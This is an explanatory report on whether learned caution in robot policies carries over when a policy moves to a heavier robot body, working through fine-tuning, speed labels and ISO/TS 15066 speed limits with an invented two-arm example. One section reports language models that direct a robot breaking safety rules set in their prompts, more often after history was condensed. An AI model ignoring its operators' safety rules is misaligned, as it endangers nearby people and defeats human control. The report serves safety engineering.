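# Learned safety behavior when a robot policy moves to a different robot body

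## Robot policies, robot bodies and where caution comes from

A robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images, the robot's own state and usually an instruction into movement commands. Most working robots still run programs that engineers wrote for one arm and one task. A policy learns from recorded data instead, and a team can adapt it to a different robot. Researchers call this cross-embodiment transfer. A robot's embodiment is its physical make-up: its links and joints, mass, gripper, sensors, actuators and low-level controller. The source robot is the one on which the policy learned a behavior, and the target robot is the one that receives the policy.

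*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind policy that adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even when the shape, sensors and degrees of freedom differ drastically. A policy often moves carefully on its source robot, slowing before contact or closing the gripper softly. If the target robot finishes its task, that does not show whether the policy still moves carefully, or whether moving that way still protects anyone.

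### From a camera image to a moving arm

Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write a policy as a probability distribution over the next $H$ actions:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid h_t, c)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, $c$ is the context (such as an instruction), and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy of this form built on a model pretrained on images and text.

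*RoboQuest* (2026) describes one such policy in simulation. At each decision, the policy receives three camera images of 224 by 224 pixels, readings of the robot's posture, and the instruction. It returns 20 actions, each made up of 12 numbers: six for the change in the hand's position and orientation, one for the gripper, three for the mobile base and two for the torso. The robot executes all 20 actions over one second before the policy computes new ones. If a person steps into the arm's path just after a decision, the policy's output doesn't change for almost a second.

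Engineers call such a short sequence an action chunk. Many systems execute only part of each chunk before replanning. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, a VLA with about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence.

A low-level controller, separate from the policy, converts each command into motor effort and has its own limits. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) used a simulated arm whose controller moves the hand at most 5 cm along each axis per command and cuts off any excess. After a policy was retrained on demonstrations played at double speed, many of its commands exceeded that limit, and success at moving a can fell from 92% to 60%. The arm's movement therefore depends on both the command and the controller.

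### What belongs to the body

A policy's inputs leave out much about the robot's body. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists text, images and numerical readings of the robot's state as inputs, and numerical actions as output. Joint angles do not reveal how much the forearm weighs, how far the arm travels after a stop command, or how hard the fingers press when the policy commands the gripper to close.

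Changing only a robot's controller can alter how the robot responds to a command. Li and colleagues doubled the gain of their simulated arm's controller, which made it correct position errors more forcefully, and left the links, motors and gripper unchanged. The stiffer arm overshot on large steps. Speeding up the demonstrations within the old command limit now lowered the success rate by 24 percentage points, and the policy recovered only when they halved the limit.

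Software can hide such differences. *Rho* (2026) describes a VLA whose interface accepts up to 32 numbers for the robot's state and up to 32 for its action, whether the robot has one arm or several. If a robot uses fewer numbers, an adapter pads the list and masks the padding during training. This is a sensible way to pool data from many robots, but a successful connection shows only that the lists have the right length.

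From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company has trained a policy on arm A, which hands small parts to a worker at a bench, and wants to run it on arm B. Arm A has 12 kg of moving parts and a payload of 1 kg, while arm B has 30 kg of moving parts and a payload of 10 kg. The gripper and whatever it holds count toward the payload, not the moving parts. Arm A has a weak gripper with soft fingers and a force sensor at the wrist. Arm B has a strong gripper with hard fingers and no force sensor, and it executes more commands per second. On arm A, the policy approaches the worker's hand slowly, grips parts gently and backs away when the wrist sensor registers a push.

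### Three sources of safe movement

Some of arm A's careful movement may come from training. Imitation learning adjusts the policy's weights until the demonstrated actions become likely. If the demonstrator slows down near a glass, the policy tends to slow down near glasses too, although no label marks this as a safety measure. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, therefore calls safety in this kind of training implicit. Reinforcement learning can make safety more explicit, because a designer can subtract reward for collisions. But the penalty competes with the reward for finishing the task, and *VLSA* (2025) points out that such training has no mechanism for enforcing a boundary while the robot runs.

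Either way, the result is learned caution, a tendency toward safer movement that is encoded in the policy's weights and that nothing outside the policy enforces. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, use arithmetic to show why a tendency is weaker than a limit. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

Caution can also come from written rules in a prompt. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) put safety rules into the prompt of a language model that directs a humanoid robot by choosing among its skills. One rule capped speed at 30% of maximum when a person was within 1 m, and another required the robot to stop when a person was within 0.5 m. They ran 40 sessions of 100 turns each with scripted commands and synthetic sensor readings, so no robot moved. Claude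 Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at or near zero violations, while GPT-4o-mini had up to 13 in a session. When they condensed the older conversation history, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 3.8 to 7.2 violations, although the rules in the prompt had not changed.

All the models were small and none was newer than 2025, so the counts may not describe current systems. The mechanism still applies, because a written rule is one more input to a model, which may or may not act on it. Bajrami and colleagues would leave numerical thresholds to deterministic monitors and use a language model for rules that are hard to encode, such as not handing over a tool blade-first.

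Hard limits are bounds on speed, force or position that something outside the policy enforces and that the policy cannot override. The AutoRT system, which Google used to collect robot data, combined written instructions with hard limits, according to OODA Loop's *Google wrote a 'Robot Constitution' to make sure its new AI droids* (2024). Its prompts instructed a language model to avoid tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. The robots also stopped when the force on their joints passed a threshold, whatever task the model had chosen, and human operators had a physical kill switch. A hard limit can still be set to the wrong value for a particular arm.

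Some systems mix these sources. Parada reports that a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can detect a nearby person and bring the robot to a safe stop. The stopping mechanism may lie outside the policy, but triggering it still depends on a model recognizing the person. Google DeepMind's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Steering at run time also mixes sources. NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* reports that such guidance in Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised safe task completion near people by 43%, by the company's own figures. That improvement is valuable, but a higher success rate doesn't guarantee safety every time. Safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace those they classify as unsafe, need their own model of the robot's body.

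### Slow approach and gentle grasping

Suppose a video shows arm A slowing as it nears the worker's hand. The video would look the same whether the demonstrators slowed there, the prompt included an instruction to slow down near people, or the controller capped the speed in that zone.

When the company copies the policy to arm B, the learned habits come with the weights, though fine-tuning may alter them. Someone has to copy the prompt as well for a written rule to carry over. The speed cap is set on arm A's controller, so an engineer has to set one separately on arm B. To find out why the arm slows down, the company can remove the text rule and raise the controller limit, one at a time and with nobody in reach, and check whether it still slows down.

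A policy may also be slow for reasons unrelated to caution, so slowness is weak evidence that it is careful. Li and colleagues examined human demonstrations for a set of simulated tasks and found that operators used a third to two thirds of the movement the controller allowed per command. Their speed far from the object was between 0.88 and 1.33 times their speed near it, so they did not generally slow down as they approached it. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) attributes operators' slowness to the equipment, because they lack a full view of the scene, cannot feel what the robot touches, and work with a delay. No person stood near the simulated arms in Li and colleagues' tasks, so their data cannot show how demonstrators would move around someone.

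A slow pace is also easy to lose because engineers usually regard it as a defect. *SpeedTuning* (2026) speeds up an existing policy without new demonstrations. Li and colleagues merged neighboring commands wherever the controller could still execute the combined command, then retrained. On the can task, successful episodes shortened from 110 steps to 92, and success rose from 92% to 96%. Both changes are improvements by the usual measures, but those measures would not show the loss if people nearby had been relying on the slower pace.

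Gentle grasping has the same possible causes. A demonstrator may have stopped closing the fingers early to spare a paper cup, someone may have written "hold it gently" in the instruction, or the gripper may have a force limit. Arm A's gripper may also be too weak to crush anything, so the command may have been "close fully" in every demonstration. In that case the policy has not learned to grip gently, and this will first become apparent on arm B, which has a stronger gripper.

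### Goals and the numbers that achieve them

The goal "do not hurt the person" can apply to any robot, but the speed, force or distance needed to achieve it depends on the robot's body. Arm B may injure someone at a speed where a bump from arm A would be harmless, because arm B has more mass moving behind its hand. Limits on contact force and pressure are based on what a human body can tolerate, and an engineer has to use them to calculate a speed limit for each arm.

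Written rules can blur this distinction. The rule "at most 30% of maximum speed within 1 m" can be applied to every robot, but maximum speed differs between robots, and so does the harm at any given speed. The speed setting in π0.7 raises a similar problem. Ai and colleagues label training episodes with their length in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500, and a user can then request a faster or slower episode. The request applies to the duration of the whole task and does not limit how fast the hand moves at any moment.

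Learned caution is even more closely tied to the robot's body, because training on arm A rewarded commands that worked on arm A. A vision-language-action (VLA) model may also have learned from its pretraining text that robots should not injure people. That knowledge may well carry over to arm B, but it does not include arm B's stopping distance.

A policy trained on many bodies might learn to adjust its caution to each, and there is some evidence that policies can adapt to a new body. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot for which the training data contained no laundry folding, and did so as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with that robot. This result demonstrates skill but not caution, since a robot can fold a shirt well at a speed that would hurt someone. Google DeepMind's model card recommends dividing safety work between a reasoning model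 for high-level judgments, low-level controllers for collision-free motion and force control, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

### Unsafe behavior and meaningless behavior

Learned caution can become unsafe on a new body when the policy does what it did before but the physical effect has changed. Arm B approaches the worker's hand at the same speed as arm A, but with 30 kg of moving parts instead of 12. Arm B's higher control rate can make this worse. If each command means "move this much further" and arm B executes more of them per second, the arm also moves faster. *SAIL* (2025) explains that extra speed introduces tracking errors, which lead the policy into situations unlike its training data. Good performance at the original speed also doesn't show how a policy will behave at another. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026)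 warns that a policy can match its expert at normal speed without reproducing how the expert's success depends on speed.

A learned behavior can't work if the new robot lacks the signal that triggers it or the command that carries it out. On arm A, the policy backs away when the wrist sensor registers a push. Arm B has no such sensor, so an engineer might fill the empty input with zeros to make the software run. But on arm A, zero meant that the hand was touching nothing, so arm B can press against a worker while the policy receives a reading that means no contact. The weights may still encode the reaction, but nothing triggers it. The same problem can occur with outputs, for example when a policy has learned to close the fingers halfway but the new gripper can only open or shut.

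Teams find and repair the two kinds of fault differently. Measuring speed and force during ordinary work can expose a behavior that has become unsafe, and the repair is often to change a numerical setting. A missing reaction may not show up in ordinary work, because on most days nobody pushes the arm. To find it, someone has to compare the two robots' sensors and commands item by item, then deliberately try to trigger the reaction. If arm B lacks the signal, changing a setting will not help, and the arm needs a sensor, a substitute estimate of force, or protection that does not rely on the policy.

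The company in the example first finds out which parts of the old behavior remain after fine-tuning on arm B. Engineers then calculate a safe speed and stopping distance, and reset grip force and contact detection. They also check what the policy's commands mean on arm B, including action normalization, the rescaling between physical units and the range used in training. They can give the model the limits of its new body and filter unsafe movements, and they must test the adapted robot before it works near people. Finally, they decide which evidence from arm A still applies to arm B and what they must establish again.

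## What fine-tuning on a new robot keeps and what it loses

To adapt its policy to arm B, the company fine-tunes it, which means recording people as they operate arm B by remote control and continuing to train the policy on those recordings. If no recording shows a worker's hand near arm B, the policy gets no new examples of how to move near one. Whether it still slows down near hands then depends on which parts of the policy the company replaces and which it trains further.

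### Fitting one policy to different bodies

A policy that controls several robots has to handle different numbers of joints and different kinds of command. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues) surveys the usual solutions. The simplest is a common format, in which developers pad shorter lists of numbers or describe every action as a movement of the robot's hand instead of its joints. The same network then controls every robot and needs no new layers for an unseen one. Other models share most of the network but give each type of robot its own input layers or its own action head, the final layers that turn the network's internal numbers into commands. *LAP* counts GR00T N1, an open model from NVIDIA, among these. X-VLA, another open model, gives each robot a soft prompt, a short list of learned numbers that the network receives with its other inputs.

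A team also chooses whether to adjust every weight in the network or keep the network fixed and train a small addition. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, taught a 27-billion-parameter model harder tasks with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a fixed network. A team can also mix old recordings into the new training set. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, did this in simulated kitchens because 50 recordings per task from the new robot could not cover all the layouts and objects.

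### What happens to a slowdown near a hand

A much simplified policy shows how these choices affect caution. Suppose its last layer sets the gripper's speed as

$$v = b + wz$$

where $z$ is 1 when the earlier layers detect a person's hand nearby and 0 otherwise. Training on arm A has produced $b = 0.5$ m/s and $w = -0.4$ m/s. The gripper therefore travels at 0.5 m/s in an empty scene and at 0.1 m/s near a hand. Like the two arms, these numbers are inventions.

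The company now records arm B at 0.8 m/s with nobody nearby, so $z = 0$ throughout. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the error. For a recorded speed $v^*$ and a squared error, the gradient for $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,(b + wz - v^*)^2 = 2\,(b + wz - v^*)\,z = 0$$

Training raises $b$ to 0.8 and leaves $w$ unchanged. If the company kept the old last layer, arm B approaches a hand at 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 m/s. It still slows down visibly, but moves four times as fast near the hand as arm A did. If the company gave arm B a new action head, $w$ starts near zero and stays there, so arm B reaches the hand at about 0.8 m/s even though the earlier layers still detect the hand. If the operators had driven arm B at only 0.3 m/s, the old layer would produce −0.1 m/s, and the arm would back away from a worker who is waiting for a part.

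Mixing in arm A's recordings doesn't correct arm B's approach speed. If the policy can learn a separate $b$ for each robot, arm A's recordings hold $w$ at −0.4, so the policy still slows down near a hand. But no recording shows what speed arm B should use when a hand is nearby, so arm B still approaches at 0.4 m/s.

Real policies rarely represent "a hand is near" with a single number, so training on empty scenes can shift their reaction to a hand in either direction. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would gradually reduce $w$ toward zero if no recording supports it. The simplified policy is useful mainly for distinguishing a habit that has vanished from one that survives with the wrong value.

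### New parts in three open models

LAP-3B, the model that Zha and colleagues released, has no robot-specific parts. During training, its language network learned to describe recorded movements in words, such as "move forward 3 cm", while a smaller network called an action expert learned the exact movements. On an unseen robot, the weights stay the same, and so do the constants that convert the model's output into physical units. Any learned tendency to move slowly therefore carries over at speeds that suited the training robots. The model has less information for gripping gently, because the robot state it receives records the gripper only as open or closed, even when the fingers have half closed around a paper cup, although the camera images may show this.

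X-VLA's soft prompts raise a different problem. Suppose arm A's operators always moved slowly, while the operators of every other robot in the training data moved fast. Training uses arm A's prompt with those slow recordings and no others, so it can store the slowness in the prompt. If it does, arm B loses the slowness because it needs a new prompt. A habit that varied within arm A's recordings, such as slowing only near a hand, is more likely stored in the shared weights, because a fixed prompt cannot by itself distinguish scenes with a hand from scenes without one. This is an inference from the design, and an experiment could prove it wrong.

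Yi and colleagues' system, EASG, keeps the robot-specific parts outside the model. Software draws the gripper's coordinate axes onto the wrist-camera image and measures the distance to the nearest surface ahead. The model then writes its action as text that gives a direction, a distance in centimeters, a rotation in degrees and a gripper opening. Software uses ordinary geometry to convert this text into joint angles for the specific arm, and the arm's low-level controller carries out the movement.

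That text has no field for speed or force. If the model writes a 6 cm step toward a hand, the controller's settings determine how fast the arm moves. Caution in the weights can only appear as shorter steps or a wider gripper opening. Everything else that made the old robot slow was in its controller and does not transfer to the new robot.

### The coverage argument

In the simplified policy, $w$ did not change because no recording on arm B included a hand. Real training data is likely to lack hands too. Arm B has not yet passed any safety checks, so a careful company keeps people away from it while operators record demonstrations.

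Chance won't fill the gap. Suppose a worker unexpectedly reaches across the bench in one of every 200 handovers. If the company records $n$ handovers, the probability that none of them includes such a reach is

$$P(\text{none}) = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right)^n$$

For 150 recordings this comes to 47%. The company would need about 600 recordings for a 95% chance of capturing at least one reach. A single example would also carry little weight, because a one-second reaction makes up one part in 3,000 of the data in 150 recordings of 20 seconds each.

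Better base models widen the gap because they need fewer recordings. Zha and colleagues fine-tuned LAP-3B to hang a roll of tape on a rack with an arm called the YAM. With 20 demonstrations it completed about half of the task on average, and the models they compared it with needed roughly 2.5 times as many. Collecting fewer demonstrations saves money on operators, but the robot can then look finished before anyone has recorded an unusual event.

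Fine-tuning retrains the policy on the situations in the new recordings, so a rarely needed habit may disappear or keep the values it had on the old robot. This is an inference about caution, and the nearest experimental support is about task success. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned four existing VLAs on a UR3, a small six-jointed arm, with 50 demonstrations per task, and then changed the position, orientation and color of the objects. The best of the four, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, fell from 96.7% success to 40.2%. All four lost between 56 and 61 percentage points, although the operators had deliberately varied positions and orientations while recording. EASG, which uses a general vision-language model and no robot demonstrations, fell from 79.4% to 77.3%.

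The drop after small changes to the objects shows how narrow the effect of 50 demonstrations can be. It doesn't show that fine-tuning erased an ability, because the comparison doesn't include the four models' scores from before fine-tuning. EASG also uses a different model, so its stability may have more than one cause. Objects in new places are a much milder change than a person's hand in a scene that never contained one.

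Operators can deliberately record the missing situations, for example by placing a dummy hand in arm B's path and demonstrating the slowdown at a speed engineers have calculated for arm B. Without that figure, an operator who has spent months on arm A may repeat arm A's pace, and the recordings would then consistently teach the policy the wrong speed.

### Speed labels

π0.7 has an explicit control for pace, the episode-length label, which makes it a useful case for what happens to a learned speed on another body. Ai and colleagues also label each episode with a quality score from 1 to 5 and note whether the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. When the robot runs, they request quality 5, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile for the task. In other words, they ask for an episode shorter than about 85% of those recorded.

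They sometimes strengthen the request. The model produces an action by repeatedly adjusting a random draft. At each step it can compute one adjustment with the labels, $g_{\text{label}}$, and another without them, $g_{\text{none}}$, and then use

$$g = g_{\text{label}} + \beta\,(g_{\text{label}} - g_{\text{none}}) = g_{\text{none}} + (1+\beta)(g_{\text{label}} - g_{\text{none}})$$

Ai and colleagues use $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2, which gives the labels 2.3 to 3.2 times their normal effect on each adjustment. This moves the model's behavior further toward whatever distinguished the short, high-scoring episodes, but it doesn't make the arm faster by the same factor.

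Learned caution may be among the things lost. If operators slowed down or waited when someone came near, those episodes ran longer, so a request for a short episode favors recordings in which nobody got in the way. None of the three labels describes force, contact or distance from a person, so the request cannot distinguish careful slowness from fumbling. Whether π0.7 loses caution this way is an open question. Someone could test it by changing the length label while a dummy hand lies in the arm's path.

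The label is measured in time steps, which causes a separate problem when the robot changes. In these experiments, the UR5e, a heavier industrial arm, runs at 20 steps per second and the other robots run at 50, so a label of 2,000 steps means 100 seconds on the UR5e but 40 seconds on the others. If an engineer copies a label from a 50-step robot to the UR5e, the request becomes slower, which is probably harmless. If the engineer copies one in the opposite direction, the robot is told to do the same task in 40% of the time. Arm B executes more commands per second than arm A, so the company would make the dangerous mistake if it copied arm A's labels to arm B. The model may partly compensate because its training data showed what each label looked like on each training robot, but it has no such data for a new robot.

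Reaction time also changes with the control rate. π0.7 computes 50 steps at a time and executes 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a new plan. At 50 steps per second, it switches every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. On the UR5e, which runs at 20 steps per second, the same settings give 0.75 or 1.25 seconds. A policy that reacts to a hand in the same way on both robots can therefore start reacting more than half a second later on the UR5e.

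### What the transfer experiments measured

Recent studies have tested how well robot policies keep their task skills on a different body. Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 on two robots introduced only after the main training, the SO101 (a small low-cost arm) and a robot from Dexmate. Zha and colleagues tested LAP-3B zero-shot, meaning on robots that were not in its training data. Yi and colleagues trained their model on a UR3 and then ran it on a seven-jointed arm from Flexiv.

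| Result | Training data from the new robot | Trials | Success on the new robot | What the reported scores cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues: π0.7 folds shirts on a two-armed UR5e | Other tasks, but no folding | Not given for the policy; 30 for human operators | 80%, against 80.6% for the operators | Success and task progress |
| Zha and colleagues: LAP-3B on three unseen arms | None | 120 (20 for each of two tasks per arm) | 52% on average | Success |
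| Google DeepMind: On-Device 2 on SO101 and Dexmate | Increasing hours of data per task | Not given | SO101: from 6.7% to 53.3%; Dexmate: from 24.4% to 75.6% | Success |
| Yi and colleagues: from UR3 to Flexiv, six tasks | None | Probably 30 per task | 62.2%, against 63.9% on the UR3 | Success |

None of these scores includes speed, force, collisions or human interventions. The scoring rules for π0.7, for example, award points for each shirt fold whose edges align within 5 inches and for the neatness of the result. Outside the transfer tests, Ai and colleagues do award a point for driving through a doorway without bumping into it, so they can score contact when a task calls for it. Google DeepMind says it tracked collision rates and motion quality on specific robots, but its model card gives no figures.

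The comparison with human operators is fairly demanding. Ten people from the most experienced 2% of the company's operators made three attempts each, with no practice at folding on the UR5e. But π0.7 had already trained on the UR5e for other tasks, so the result concerns a new combination of task and robot, not a new robot. LAP-3B is the closer comparison for the company with arm B, which the policy has never controlled.

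LAP-3B succeeded 52% of the time on the unseen arms, while the five existing open VLAs that Zha and colleagues tested on the same arms all scored zero. Most of those models also failed on a robot setup that was in LAP-3B's training data, so the change of robot doesn't explain the whole gap. The exception was a version of π0.5 with extra training on that setup, which matched LAP-3B there but scored zero on the unseen arms. One of those arms was a Franka with a different gripper and wrist camera, so a policy can evidently lose all its skill after a fairly small hardware change. The fairest comparison is with models that Zha and colleagues trained on the same data with other ways of representing actions, and the best of these had about half of LAP-3B's success rate.

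Yi and colleagues' average success rates for the two arms differ by less than two percentage points. They used 30 trials per task in their main tests, and every score in the UR3-to-Flexiv comparison is a multiple of one thirtieth. If they used 30 here too, the UR3 succeeded 115 times out of 180 and the Flexiv 112. That is a very small loss for a different arm with an extra joint, and it fits the design of EASG, in which geometry outside the model handles most of the change. Because of that design, the two arms could have moved at quite different speeds without affecting these success rates.

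Google DeepMind's figures rise steeply with more data, so a company would reasonably collect more hours. The previous version of the model reached only 6.7% on the SO101 and 33.3% on the Dexmate robot. More hours bring more chances to record an unusual event, but also more training on ordinary scenes, so we can't tell from the curve whether a rarely needed habit would strengthen or weaken.

### Whether shared experience helps with safety

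Policies can do more than replay old movements, which is the best argument for optimism. On the lighter robot that supplied most of the folding data, operators often tilted the gripper and held the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the way that robot's arms are mounted. In another task, operators of the small two-armed robot held a bag open with one arm while the other put a shirt inside. π0.7 used a single UR5e arm, which has the reach to drop the shirt in from above. A policy that can adapt its grasp to a new body might also be able to adapt its speed.

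π0.7's training data included the UR5e doing other tasks, and the people operating that heavy, awkward arm presumably moved it with some care. The policy could plausibly have learned how people move a UR5e and applied the same pace to shirts. If people were nearby in some of those recordings, it could also have learned to slow the UR5e around them. A company could encourage this transfer by recording many different tasks on arm B, some with a dummy hand in the scene, before fine-tuning for the handover.

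But fine-tuning teaches grasping more reliably than caution. The robot drops the shirt if it grasps at a bad angle, so successful recordings on the UR5e contain good angles, and the camera images show the arm's shape. It can still fold the shirt well at a dangerous speed, though, and the images don't show the mass behind the gripper. The policy learns a safe speed from the recordings only if the operators happened to use one, and the usual success score doesn't show when they didn't.

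Training on more varied robots should help, within limits. Sridhar and colleagues trained policies on three simulated arms, then adapted them to new robots using 50 demonstrations per task, with 100 trials per evaluation. They also trained the policies to predict features that stay similar across robots, such as the path the gripper will follow in the image. On two new arms with a familiar gripper, policies pretrained on 3,000 demonstrations per task from the other arms often matched or beat policies pretrained on 900 demonstrations from the new arm itself. When one of those two arms had an unfamiliar gripper, the policies pretrained on other arms lagged well behind.

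That last comparison keeps the arm the same and changes the gripper, so it is unusually informative about whether a learned gentle grip will transfer. Transfer was weakest when the gripper changed. The simulated robots also all shared one controller and one type of action, so moving a policy between real robots adds differences that this test left out.

The number of different robot bodies in the training data probably matters more than the number of recordings. To learn how a safe speed depends on the body, a policy needs examples of many bodies near people, each moving at a speed that is right for it. Zha and colleagues point out that Open X-Embodiment, a large shared dataset, covers only a few dozen types of robot. Even if every one of them had worked carefully around people, the policy would have only a few dozen examples of how safe speed varies with the body. That might be enough for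 an arm similar to those in the dataset, but the policy would have to extrapolate for an unusually heavy one.

Large datasets also make it hard to tell what a policy has transferred. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions one of π0.7's showcase demonstrations, in which a person coaches the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The training data already included a clip of a different arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they often cannot tell which tasks are new to the model. The source of cautious behavior is just as hard to identify. If π0.7 moves carefully on a UR5e, it may have learned to do so from another robot's data or from the UR5e's own, and only the former would suggest that it will also be careful on an unfamiliar arm.

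### Measuring the habit before and after the move

The company can find out what survived with a fairly simple measurement. It puts a dummy hand in the handover position, keeps people out of reach, and records the gripper's speed at fixed distances from the dummy. It repeats the run without the dummy, first on arm A and then on arm B after fine-tuning. The ratio

$$r = \frac{v_{\text{hand}}}{v_{\text{empty}}}$$

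describes how strongly the policy reacts. In the simplified example, arm A has $r = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. Arm B with the old last layer has $r = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, and arm B with a new action head has $r = 1$, which means that the slowdown has gone. The ratio shows whether the habit exists, but only the speed itself can show whether it is adequate. An arm can have an excellent ratio and still arrive too fast.

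The same method works for gripping. The company replaces the part with a force gauge of similar shape and records the peak force on each arm, first when the policy is instructed to hold a sturdy object and then when it is instructed to hold a fragile one. If arm B applies the same force both times, either the policy no longer distinguishes the objects or the gripper cannot produce the difference in force that the policy commands.

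These runs also have to record task success, because a failing policy can look careful. When Zha and colleagues trained a comparison model to write its movements as digits, it ended up predicting almost no movement, so it would have seemed gentle if judged on speed alone.

Suppose the company runs the test and measures 0.4 m/s near the dummy on arm B. The policy still recognizes the situation and responds, so the company doesn't have to teach the habit from scratch. But it needs to know what speed is slow enough for an arm with 30 kg of moving parts, and no recording from arm A contains that number.

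## Calculating a safe speed and stopping distance for the new robot

Arm B approached the dummy hand at 0.4 m/s. Whether that is slow enough depends on how the company plans to protect the worker. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person as long as force and pressure stay below set limits, so an engineer calculates the highest speed that keeps contact within those limits. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before a person comes within reach, so the engineer calculates the distance needed to do so in time. The handover needs both methods because the worker has to reach for the part at the end but has no reason to be near the arm while it fetches the next one.

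### Which rules apply

The usual method for calculating a contact speed comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of the standard ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of its requirements. The separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative (required), and the contact limits are in Annex M, which is informative (guidance). Annex M keeps the 2016 limits and method, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli's *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a standard of its own, so the company should check which document is current.

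The 2025 edition does not use the term "collaborative robot". In ISO's view only an application can be collaborative, and the application includes the workpieces, the program and the equipment around the arm. Approval of the handover with arm A therefore doesn't extend to the same handover with arm B. The standard covers industrial workplaces with adult workers. It excludes consumer products and places open to the public, so a team moving a policy to a household robot would need other rules.

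### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 reduces a collision to two masses with a spring between them. One mass represents the robot, the other represents the part of the body it hits, and the spring represents the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation in full, using these quantities:

- $v$, the speed of the robot relative to the body part just before contact, in m/s
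- $m_R$, the robot's effective mass, which is the mass it presents in the collision, in kg
- $m_H$, the effective mass of the body part, in kg
- $k$, the stiffness of the body part, in N/m
- $F$, the highest permitted force on that body part, in N

As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed $v_*$. The compression peaks at that moment, and so does the force. Total momentum stays constant, so

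$$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_*$$

The spring now holds the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1/m_H + 1/m_R}$$

Engineers call $\mu$ the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring under a force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$ of energy. Setting the two energies equal gives the permissible speed:

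$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The same equation in the form $F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$ predicts the peak force at a known speed.

For the robot's effective mass, ISO/TS 15066 offers an estimate:

$$m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L$$

$M$ is the total mass of the moving parts and $m_L$ is the payload, including the gripper. Arm A has an effective mass of 12/2 + 1 = 7 kg, and arm B has 30/2 + 10 = 25 kg.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) argue in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* that the formula makes the speed limit too strict because it treats the collision as fully inelastic, as if the two bodies stuck together. Zanella and colleagues answer that the derivation ends at the moment of greatest compression, so it doesn't matter whether the bodies bounce apart afterward. Their argument seems right, although it still ignores any energy that the tissue absorbs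 before that moment.

The force limits come from measurements of pain. Zanella and colleagues trace them mainly to a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the slow-pressing limit, because tissue tolerates a brief load better. People feel pain before they are injured, so the limits include some margin against injury, but the specification states that they rest on few experiments and may change.

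### The same habit on two arms

Suppose the policy also learned on arm A to carry parts past the worker's chest at 0.6 m/s. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest, which are an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and a force limit of 140 N, which doubles to 280 N for a brief contact.

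For arm A, the reduced mass is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{1/40 + 1/7} \approx 5.96 \text{ kg}$$

and the permissible speed is

$$v_A = \frac{280}{\sqrt{5.96 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.73 \text{ m/s}$$

For arm B, $\mu_B$ is about 15.4 kg and the permissible speed is about 0.45 m/s. At 0.6 m/s, the predicted peak force is about 232 N on arm A, which is within the limit, and 372 N on arm B, which exceeds the limit by a third. The policy's learned speed is therefore too fast for arm B, even if fine-tuning has preserved it perfectly.

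The robot's mass affects the speed limit less for a worker's hand than for the chest, because the hand is much lighter. The hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm, and again a limit of 280 N for a brief contact. If the hand is free to move, arm A may hit it at up to 1.38 m/s and arm B at up to 1.34 m/s. These limits are close because the hand is so light that either arm pushes it aside. The reduced mass is 0.55 kg with arm A and 0.59 kg with arm B, and even an infinitely heavy robot could not raise it above 0.6 kg.

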